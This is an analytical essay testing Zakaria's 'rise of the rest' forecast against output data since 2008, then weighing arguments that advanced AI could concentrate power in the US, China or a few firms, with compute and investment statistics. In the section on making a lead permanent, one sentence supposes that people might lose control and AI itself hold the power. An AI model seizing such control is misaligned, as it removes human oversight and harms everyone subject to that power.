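# Zakaria's "Rise of the Rest" and the Argument That AI Will Reconcentrate Global Power

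## What Zakaria argued in 2008 and how the forecast fared

"The rise of the rest" is the journalist Fareed Zakaria's name for the simultaneous growth in wealth and influence of many non-Western countries. It is the central idea of *The Post-American World*, which he published in May 2008 while editor of *Newsweek International*. He argued that more countries were gaining a meaningful share of power, and that the United States would remain the strongest but lose some of its freedom to dictate to others. Other writers have since argued that advanced artificial intelligence could reverse this trend and concentrate power in one state, in the United States and China together, or in a few firms. Most of them are not responding to Zakaria, but they reach the opposite conclusion about how widely power will be shared. His forecast can now be checked against events since 2008.

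### The third power shift

In *The Rise of the Rest* (2008), an extract from the book, Zakaria counted three great power shifts in modern history. The first was the rise of the Western world from around the fifteenth century, which brought modern science, commerce and the industrial revolution. The second was the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. The third, the rise of the rest, was under way as he wrote. He thought the second had caused it, because American officials and businessmen had spent sixty years urging other countries to open their markets and take up trade and technology, and those countries were now doing so.

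The first step in Zakaria's causal chain was stability. He cited a University of Maryland team that had found wars declining since the mid-1980s. Better fiscal and monetary policy had also largely ended hyperinflation in countries such as Turkey and Brazil. The second step was open markets, with world trade growing by 133 percent in fifteen years. The third was technology, most of which rich countries had already invented. A poor country can buy or copy a steel mill or a phone network and run it with cheaper labour. Economists call the result catch-up growth. It can be much faster than growth in the richest countries, because copying costs less than inventing, but it slows as a country runs out of things to copy.

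The rich countries of recent centuries had been small, whereas China and India together had 2.5 billion people, so even a modest income per head would make them very large economies. Zakaria expected wealth to lead to influence by raising national pride. Newly successful countries would want more freedom of action, and America's "unimpeded influence" would shrink even while Americans grew richer. Trade could benefit every country at once, but he did not think every country could gain influence at once.

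Zakaria's favourite piece of evidence was that 124 countries grew by more than 4 percent in both 2006 and 2007, over 30 of them in Africa. In Brookings' *The Post American World* (2008), the transcript of a public discussion of the book, he explained that he had counted them himself from World Bank tables and that about 90 were growing by more than 5 percent. He used the count to argue that the change was broader than the rise of China, or even of Asia. To support the same point, he cited the fund manager Antoine van Agtmael's list of 25 likely future multinationals, which had four companies each from Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan and only two from China. He also listed the world's tallest buildings, biggest malls and largest Ferris wheel, few of them still American, and admitted that such lists were "arbitrary and a bit silly".

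The count of 124 is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers two years near the top of a credit and commodity boom, and Zakaria himself described the bubbles and $100 oil. A growth rate is also a poor measure of relative weight when a country starts from almost nothing.

Zakaria thought industrial, financial, social and cultural power were moving away from American dominance. But at the military and political level, he thought the world was still unipolar, with a single dominant state. China had about 20 nuclear missiles that could reach the United States, against 830 American ones that could reach China, and Russia's military budget was a twentieth of the Pentagon's. Zakaria also doubted that the rising countries wanted to close the military gap. Since Japan and Germany recovered in the 1960s and 1970s, countries that grew rich had chosen to do so inside the existing order instead of building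 empires. At Brookings he borrowed the political scientist John Ikenberry's line that the Western order is easy to join and hard to overturn. But he called China "a hard case" that wanted to dominate Taiwan and the South China Sea and would probably want more later.

Zakaria therefore advised Washington to obey the rules it wrote for others and to bring the rising powers into the institutions that ran the world economy, such as the G8, which still did not include China, India or Brazil. He wanted it to keep good relations with all of the new powers, as Bismarck's Germany had with its neighbours, rather than balance against whichever power was growing, as Britain had. American politics worried him most. He thought the economy was in good shape but that Congress had become unable to pass a sensible law on immigration, health care or energy.

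The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, held a similar view. It projected that American dominance would be "much diminished" by 2025 and that the country would remain superior in only one key area, military power. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, quoted the projection in Project Syndicate's *American Power in the Twenty-First Century*, but thought decline was the wrong way to frame the problem.

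### World output since 2008

Whether the forecast came true depends a lot on how one measures an economy. Market exchange rates convert each country's output into dollars at the going price of its currency. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for local prices, so a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as the same haircut in Chicago. The choice makes a big difference for poorer countries. India's output in 2025 was about $3.9 trillion at market rates and $17.3 trillion at PPP.

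The PPP shares below come from *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), a working paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisers that uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) data on a consistent basis. The year in its table closest to the book's publication is 2010. The market-rate shares also rest on IMF figures, and the 2025 world total of $118.2 trillion comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The market-rate shares for 2010 are approximate.

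| Share of world output (%) | Market rates, 2010 | Market rates, 2025 | PPP, 2010 | PPP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 26 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| China | 9 | 17 | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| India | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Brazil | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Starting from 2008 makes little difference. The American share at market rates was about 23 percent then too. Between 2008 and 2025, China's economy grew from roughly 31 percent of the size of America's to 64 percent at market rates, and from 62 percent to 134 percent at PPP.

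Zakaria's forecast looks right on PPP figures, and if anything cautious. China's economy is now larger than that of the United States, and its income per head has risen from 18 percent of the world average in 1992 to 112 percent. Sanyal and colleagues estimate that China also accounts for almost 30 percent of world investment, against 12 percent for the United States.

At market exchange rates, the American share of world output has risen. The political scientist Michael Beckley noted in *Foreign Affairs* (2025) that the United States had the same 26 percent share in the early 1990s, at the height of its dominance. The American and eurozone economies were nearly equal in size in 2008, and the American one is now about twice as large. It is also about 30 percent larger than the combined economies of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia and Southeast Asia, up from 10 percent a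 decade earlier.

The two measures have moved in opposite directions since 2020. At market rates, China's output fell from about 71 percent of America's to 64 percent. At PPP, China's share of world output rose from 18.5 to 19.6 percent, while America's fell from 15.2 to 14.6. China was still adding real output faster than the United States, but American prices rose more than Chinese ones and the exchange rate did not make up the difference, so the dollar value of American output grew faster than that of Chinese output.

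Current dollars and PPP each capture part of a country's power. A government that wants to buy foreign oil or lend to its neighbours needs money that foreigners accept, and in *The Strange Triumph of a Broken America* Beckley calls current dollars the clearest gauge of purchasing power in international markets. A government that pays its own soldiers and builds ships in its own yards gets more for its money than the exchange rate suggests, which is a reason to look at PPP. Both measures also contain errors. PPP depends on price surveys, and around the time of the book, new surveys had just led the IMF to lower its estimate of China's share of 2007 world output to almost 11 percent, as reported in *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions*. Beckley also argues that China's real economy is smaller than the Communist Party claims, and if he is right, both measures overstate it.

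Zakaria's word "rest" is a problem on any measure, because the gains were concentrated in China and India. Between 2010 and 2025 the two countries together gained almost ten percentage points of world output at PPP. Indonesia and Turkey gained a little, Nigeria's share did not change, and the shares of Brazil, Mexico and South Africa all fell. The table by Sanyal and colleagues lists only 35 countries that were already large in 1992, which leaves out later successes such as Vietnam, but all the unlisted countries combined held roughly 15 percent of world output in 2010 and 16 percent in 2025. Brazil had as many companies on van Agtmael's list as any other country, yet its output in dollars was about $2.2 trillion in 2010 and $2.3 trillion in 2025.

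Billions of people did become richer, and a country whose share of the world economy stays flat is still growing as fast as the world. In relative terms, though, "the rise of everyone else" was mostly the rise of two very large Asian countries, with China well ahead of India.

### Kagan's objection and Zakaria's revisions

Zakaria published a revised edition, *Release 2.0*, in 2011. He thought the financial crisis, which struck between the two editions, strengthened his case, since the failed practices were American and other countries would be slower to take American advice. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *How the American dream went global*, that the world was moving to "an era of greater multipolarity", with several centers of power. Nye thought he had become too gloomy. Replying in *Foreign Policy* (2011) to an essay Zakaria had written for *Time*, Nye complained that talk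 of decline mixes up different things. One is imperial overstretch, but American defence spending was half its Cold War share of national output. Another is the rise of other countries, which need not push the leader out of first place.

The historian Robert Kagan went further in *Not Fade Away* (2012), an essay republished by Brookings. In 2004 Zakaria had credited the United States with a "comprehensive uni-polarity" unlike anything since Rome, but by 2008 he was writing about a post-American world. Kagan argued that the fundamentals of American power had not shifted that much in four years, and that the American share of world output had held steady even after the recession. Pankaj Mishra had noticed the same change in Zakaria's position in a review for the London Review of Books. Zakaria had added "That was then" after reprinting large parts of an older article in which American dominance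 "now seems self-evident".

Kagan's objection has held up, at least at market exchange rates. But a steady American share does not refute Zakaria, who had said from the start that the book was about others rising and that the United States would stay on top. His case depends on who holds the other three quarters of world output. Much of China's gain at market rates matched losses by Japan and Europe, which are American allies, so the combined share of the United States and its allies fell even though the American share did not. Kagan could answer that the combined share is still considerably larger than everyone else's. Zakaria himself later put the United States and the countries aligned with it over Ukraine at about 60 percent of world output and 65 percent of military spending.

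In 2008 Zakaria had attributed the spread of power to other countries' success, but by 2019 he also blamed the United States for wasting its own. American hegemony had died "sometime in the last two years", he wrote in *The Self-Destruction of American Power* (2019). He thought China's rise would have weakened any dominant state, however skilful, but he put much of the blame on Washington for the Iraq war, for losing interest in the world after the Soviet collapse, and for the first Trump administration's withdrawal from trade agreements and alliances. Instead of 124 fast-growing countries, he now described one serious rival, China, and one spoiler, Russia.

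Zakaria's 2008 forecast failed most clearly on Russia. He had expected rising states to prefer getting rich inside the existing international system. He judged that Russia had done little compared with past aggressors, and he cited American influence in Ukraine as a sign of how the balance of power had tilted. In 2023 he still thought his forecast described China fairly well, but by then Russia had invaded Ukraine twice.

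Zakaria made his most important revision in *The Self-Doubting Superpower* (2023), where he conceded most of Kagan's point about resources. The American share of world output was roughly what it had been in 1980 or 1990. American income per head, measured by purchasing power, had gone from 17 percent above Japan's in 1990 to 54 percent above it. Four of the world's ten most valuable companies had been American in 1989, and nine were by 2023. He kept the label "post-American" by distinguishing power, meaning hard economic, technological and military resources, from influence, meaning the ability to make another country do what it otherwise would not have done. He argued that the United States had less influence than before.

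Zakaria's main example was Turkey, which had once depended on Washington for security and for rescue in economic crises. In 2003 its parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy a Russian missile system despite belonging to NATO, and in 2019 it attacked America's Kurdish allies in Syria.

The distinction is reasonable, but it saves only part of the thesis. In 2008 Zakaria had said that industry and finance were moving away from American dominance. By 2023 he thought the United States commanded the leading technologies and had twice as many of the most important banks as any other country. The power that had spread was the ability to refuse the United States. Nobody has a good way to measure that ability, so the argument rests on chosen cases. Turkey's refusal in 2003 fits the argument poorly because it came five years before the book,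 during what Zakaria's 2019 essay calls the high point of American power. Perhaps allies could always say no, and Americans noticed it more once they had begun to worry about decline.

Zakaria also acknowledged that the numbers could support a quite different picture, with two powers far above the rest, since China's economy and military budget each exceeded those of the next three countries combined. He briefly mentioned artificial intelligence, treating it as one more industry in which the United States was ahead. American AI start-ups had attracted $26 billion of venture capital in 2023, about six times as much as China's, and he listed this among the reasons for Americans to be less anxious.

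## How a lead in AI could reverse the spread of power

Zakaria's forecast relied on catch-up growth, in which poorer countries benefit from copying technology and from cheap labour. Advanced AI might weaken both advantages and let the leader pull away. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what would happen if one project built a machine far more intelligent than any person before its rivals did. He thought the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). Bostrom compared how long the machine takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far behind the second project is. If the machine takes a month and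 the second project is a year behind, the leader will have a machine far beyond human ability before any other project reaches roughly human level.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) shifted attention from a single machine to the total amount of research AI could do, and treated the concentration of power as one of several dangers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition than Bostrom's, under which the holder must be able to get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely.

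The full argument has five steps. AI takes over AI research, so the leader's models improve faster. Those models replace human workers across the economy. The leader's output outgrows everyone else's. The leader then turns its wealth and technology into military power, and uses that power to stop anyone from catching up.

### Automated AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which rises by less than 5 percent a year. Part of this growth comes from training, where three trends multiply together to give a gain of more than 30 times a year. Developers use about 4.5 times more compute (specialised chips and data centres) each year for their largest training runs. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements after the main training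 run, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of three. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress could then fit into a decade.

AI research should be among the first fields affected, because so much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers. By late 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had measured models' time horizons for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6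 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models did much worse at research work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

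The companies have also begun to publish figures on AI's role in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder coding tasks involved in running trained models. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models, so it is weak evidence taken alone.

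METR's staff spent mid-August to late October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, and that the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

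Google DeepMind's results were different. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and the lab now needs AI's help to keep up its old pace. The October report is still the better evidence because it rests on measurements rather than an interview.

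Naam (2026) criticizes the forecasts more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extrapolations from METR's tasks imply that models can handle, at 80 percent reliability, work 33 times longer than OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than Google sees. Real research is messier than a benchmark. This is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon could replace a researcher for three days. It is a weaker reason to doubt that research is speeding up, because an agent that finishes many short tasks can still save a lot of time.

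AI is probably speeding up AI research at some leading companies, perhaps by a factor of two at one of them. For a lead to run away, each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips. He thinks a doubling of research speed without a matching acceleration in compute rules out the strongest version of this objection, but a compute shortage could still slow progress later. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

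### AI labour and catch-up growth

If AI can do most work, a country can add labour by building more chips and robots, then use what they produce to build still more. An economy limited by its number of workers cannot do this. Low wages, one of the two things that helped poorer countries catch up, would then be a much smaller advantage, because factory owners would have little reason to build abroad if robots cost less than workers there.

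There is a precedent for technology widening gaps between countries before it narrows them. The Trump White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a version of the post that compares late adopters of AI to cyclists in the Tour de France. Riders who stay the same number of seconds apart get further apart in metres when the road turns downhill. In the central scenario of the post's model, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay.

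The main reason to doubt that the leader would keep the gains at home is that most of the world's factories, mines and workers are outside the United States, and AI's cognitive work is worth more when combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems advising workers in Germany on how to convert existing plants to make robots. If several American companies compete to sell this advice, the German firms may keep most of the profit, and the robots will be in Germany either way. A single American company could charge monopoly prices, which is one reason the number of leading firms matters as well as the number of leading countries. Davidson also says that most economists do not expect even human-level AI to accelerate growth significantly.

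### When the leader outgrows everyone else

The size of the growth advantage matters a great deal. Suppose a state starts with 26 percent of world output, the American share at market exchange rates in 2025, and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, continuously compounded. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 26 to 74 and grows by a factor of *e* to the power of 0.2, or about 1.22, each year. Its share of world output passes half in about five years and reaches about 72 percent in ten. If it instead grows 3 points a year slower than the rest, as a mature economy might during ordinary catch-up growth, its share falls to about 18 percent in fifteen years.

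A 20-point margin would be extraordinary, since China in its fastest decades grew only roughly seven points faster than the United States. At China's margin, the state in the example would need about fifteen years to reach half of world output. A 20-point margin would multiply the state's relative size by 7.4 over ten years. Britain's share of world output rose by a similar factor, about eightfold, during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson uses this case to suggest that the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output.

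His own model needs no fixed advantage, because a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two countries start at 26 and 17, roughly the American and Chinese percentage shares of world output at market exchange rates, the first is about 1.5 times larger at the start and 6.3 times larger by the time its output has grown tenfold. But the result depends on which country starts out larger, and at purchasing power parity that is China, so the same equation would favour China. Purchasing power is arguably the better measure, since the loop depends on robots and power stations that a country builds for itself.

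Trade weakens the model further. If other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so a country with 26 percent of world output faces a bloc with 74 percent. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else in this way. The United States and its allies already have that much between them, so a bloc may be more likely to succeed than a single state. The leader would also have to limit trade that helps others keep up, and no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade could temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and thinks a government might accept the loss if its economy were doubling every year.

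He also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It might buy $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital could double every month, it would own more than the rest of the world after nine months. He estimated a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI, which would give rivals and governments nine years to respond. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company would probably have AI well beyond human level by then.

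### Fast followers and the size of the lag

A fast follower reproduces the leader's advance soon afterwards and at lower cost. If it always stays the same number of months behind, the leader's relative advantage doesn't grow. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a capability doubles 1.67 times in six months, so a follower six months behind trails by a factor of about 3.2 (2^1.67). The leader's model might complete half of all 27-hour tasks while the follower's completes half of all 8.5-hour tasks. A year later, each developer's latest model could do the same for tasks about ten times as long, and the factor would still be 3.2.

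The factor grows only if the lag lengthens or progress speeds up. A twelve-month lag gives a factor of about 10, and so does a six-month lag if the doubling time halves to 1.8 months. The other possibility is that the leader crosses a threshold where it can do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's weapons, and does it before the follower reaches the same threshold. Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" depends on either very fast progress or a threshold of this kind.

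Copying AI advances has been easy so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also train on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. He therefore expects the leader to outgrow the rest of the world only if its government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop copying, against the wishes of its own companies. He thinks a small group that had seized power or an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian countries might do this.

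A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because few people would know the secrets and nobody can plant a human spy in a team made up entirely of AI systems. The reader added that the leader would need a head start of years, or possibly months, and that the rest of the world must not attack it or cut off its trade. In a small sign that companies are already becoming more secretive, Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But products are harder to hide than methods, and a leader that sold nothing in order to protect its secrets would give up much of the growth that the argument depends on.

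### Nuclear deterrence and preventive action

An economic lead gives a state more to spend on its armed forces, but rivals with nuclear weapons can still threaten to destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner thought the military advantage from a lead in AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined better sensors and targeting, and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Others suggest that cyberattacks could stop a rival from launching, or that AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers.

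All of this would have to work almost perfectly. A defence that stopped 99 out of every 100 warheads would still let through five out of 500. Patell and Guest point out that the leader must bring the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals could defeat such schemes with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon also stresses that brilliant designs must still go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner relies on the robot factories for this, so his military claim depends on his economic one. Without very fast industrial growth, rivals would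 have years to add missiles and hide them better.

Rivals who feared that the lead could become decisive might also sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects while they still had the means, even if they were not sure that it would. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Private ownership of the leading labs might not reassure rivals. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

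Aschenbrenner's proposed solution was a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share AI's peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the technology's spread. Patell and Guest explain that China might not believe the promise, because the gains from breaking it would be enormous and leaders who made it sincerely could change their minds or lose office. They still think restraint could help, because a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is coming, or expects it to be temporary, needs less reassurance before it decides against war. This seems right, though restraint is more a way to avoid a war than a reason to think one side will dominate.

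### Making the lead permanent

A temporary lead would interrupt the spread of power but not permanently reverse it. Davidson notes that even a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. The leader could prevent this by forcing every other country to stop developing advanced AI. He also describes a more exotic route, in which the leader claims most of the solar system's energy while still ahead. About a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so control of the rest would outweigh any economy on Earth.

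To make its dominance last, a state that won such a race would also have to stay stable internally, and Amadori and colleagues observe that nobody knows whether it could. Every route to lasting dominance assumes that people keep control of the AI. If they lose control, the AI may hold the power instead of any country.

### Sullivan and Feldman's three questions

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the site Kritik Bakis republished from *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a useful way to sort these assumptions. Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman had built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether catching up will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two answers, which gives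 eight possible worlds.

| Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | A race whose winner could gain an enduring advantage |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | A "unipolar AI moment" for the United States |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread to many countries and groups |
| Yes | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| No | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race between two countries |
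| No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| No | Easy | Racing | A contest over whose systems the world adopts |
| No | Easy | Not racing | A technology much like earlier ones, such as 5G |

Only the first two rows fit lasting dominance by one state, and in the first that state could be China. Even in the second row, dominance may not last, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. The fifth row is closer to power concentrated in two countries. The eight worlds are not equally likely, so the first two rows don't imply a one-in-four chance of lasting dominance.

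The table also leaves out nuclear weapons. "Hard to catch up" means that China lacks comparable AI, but China might still have enough missiles to refuse American demands. The full conclusion therefore requires superintelligence, slow copying and a way around deterrence, all before rivals intervene. The company reports from 2026 mainly concern the first requirement. They show how fast the leaders are moving but contain very little about how long a rival would need to copy them.

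## The evidence that AI power is gathering in two countries and a few firms

A country or company that wants to copy a leading AI model needs chips to train its own version and more chips to run it for customers. Compute is therefore a rough guide to who can stay near the frontier, and it is easier to count than talent or trade secrets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems found through company announcements, existing lists and web searches. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing performance in the dataset, and China about 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which once ranked high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

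The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so finding one more system could shift the shares noticeably. China's share appeared to reach 40 percent in early 2022 before falling back, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real change. They also recorded the location of each machine, though its users may be elsewhere.

### How much compute China has

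Epoch AI, a research group that worked on the 2025 study, has since tried to track the chips themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate, as of October 2026, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The group also counts chips by owner instead of location. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

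That last figure leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a lower figure for smuggling but adds China's smaller chipmakers and about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad. A colleague's estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total.

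| What counts as China's compute, around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made (Epoch AI) | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | about 1.8 million | about 9% |
| All chips in China, plus rented foreign compute (ChinaTalk) | about 2.8 million | about 14% |

The shares use Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the whole world. ChinaTalk's range for China is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so China could plausibly have access to about a tenth to a quarter of the total. But the million it rents would be the least dependable part in a crisis. Much of that capacity is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Malaysia that links Oracle with ByteDance, which created TikTok. American export controls generally allow such renting now, but Washington could change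 that.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, has a low peak speed but runs trained models well. Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest.

Even with these corrections, the evidence on compute alone points to one dominant country, the United States, with China a distant second, and the gap in chips may be growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

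### Frontier models and investment

The case for two dominant countries is stronger when one counts models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Such counts give small and huge models equal weight. The writer Dror Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, and by August 2026 the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. The database covers only selected models, and Epoch AI has had little data on the largest closed ones since early 2025, so the exact split between the two countries is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the rest of the world is far behind. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls France's Mistral the only real European AI company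 and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one public leaderboard.

China gets more out of its chips than its share of compute would suggest. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes Chinese companies as catching up in models and infrastructure despite scarce compute. It attributes this to export restrictions, which pushed the companies to find their own ways around the shortage. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

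Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By May 2026, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Few governments could match either figure, though the two measure different things and can't be compared to calculate growth. Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate in *The AI Divide* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the United States and China attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined.

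### The firms that own chips and the firms that use them

In 2019, governments and universities still owned most of the compute in the 2025 dataset, but by 2025 companies owned about 80 percent. Ownership has also become more concentrated among companies. By Epoch AI's count, the five American giants' share of world AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

The companies that build the best models mostly don't own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, especially Google DeepMind's, which runs from 1 to 2.5 million. Still, OpenAI alone was probably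 using about as much compute as all the chips inside China could supply.

Those five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, placing advertisements and running less advanced models. This may not last, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total triples. In a simple illustration in Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them and both keep up that pace. They reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. At that point they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and to keep quadrupling, spending would have to more than double each year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. So either the labs' growth slows within a few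 years or a very small number of firms end up using most of the world's AI chips.

### Why middle powers may not catch up

Winter-Levy and Leicht, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think AI could break the pattern of catching up that Zakaria relied on, at least for what they call AI middle powers. These countries, such as France, India and the United Kingdom, have money and capable governments but lack the scale to build frontier models alone.

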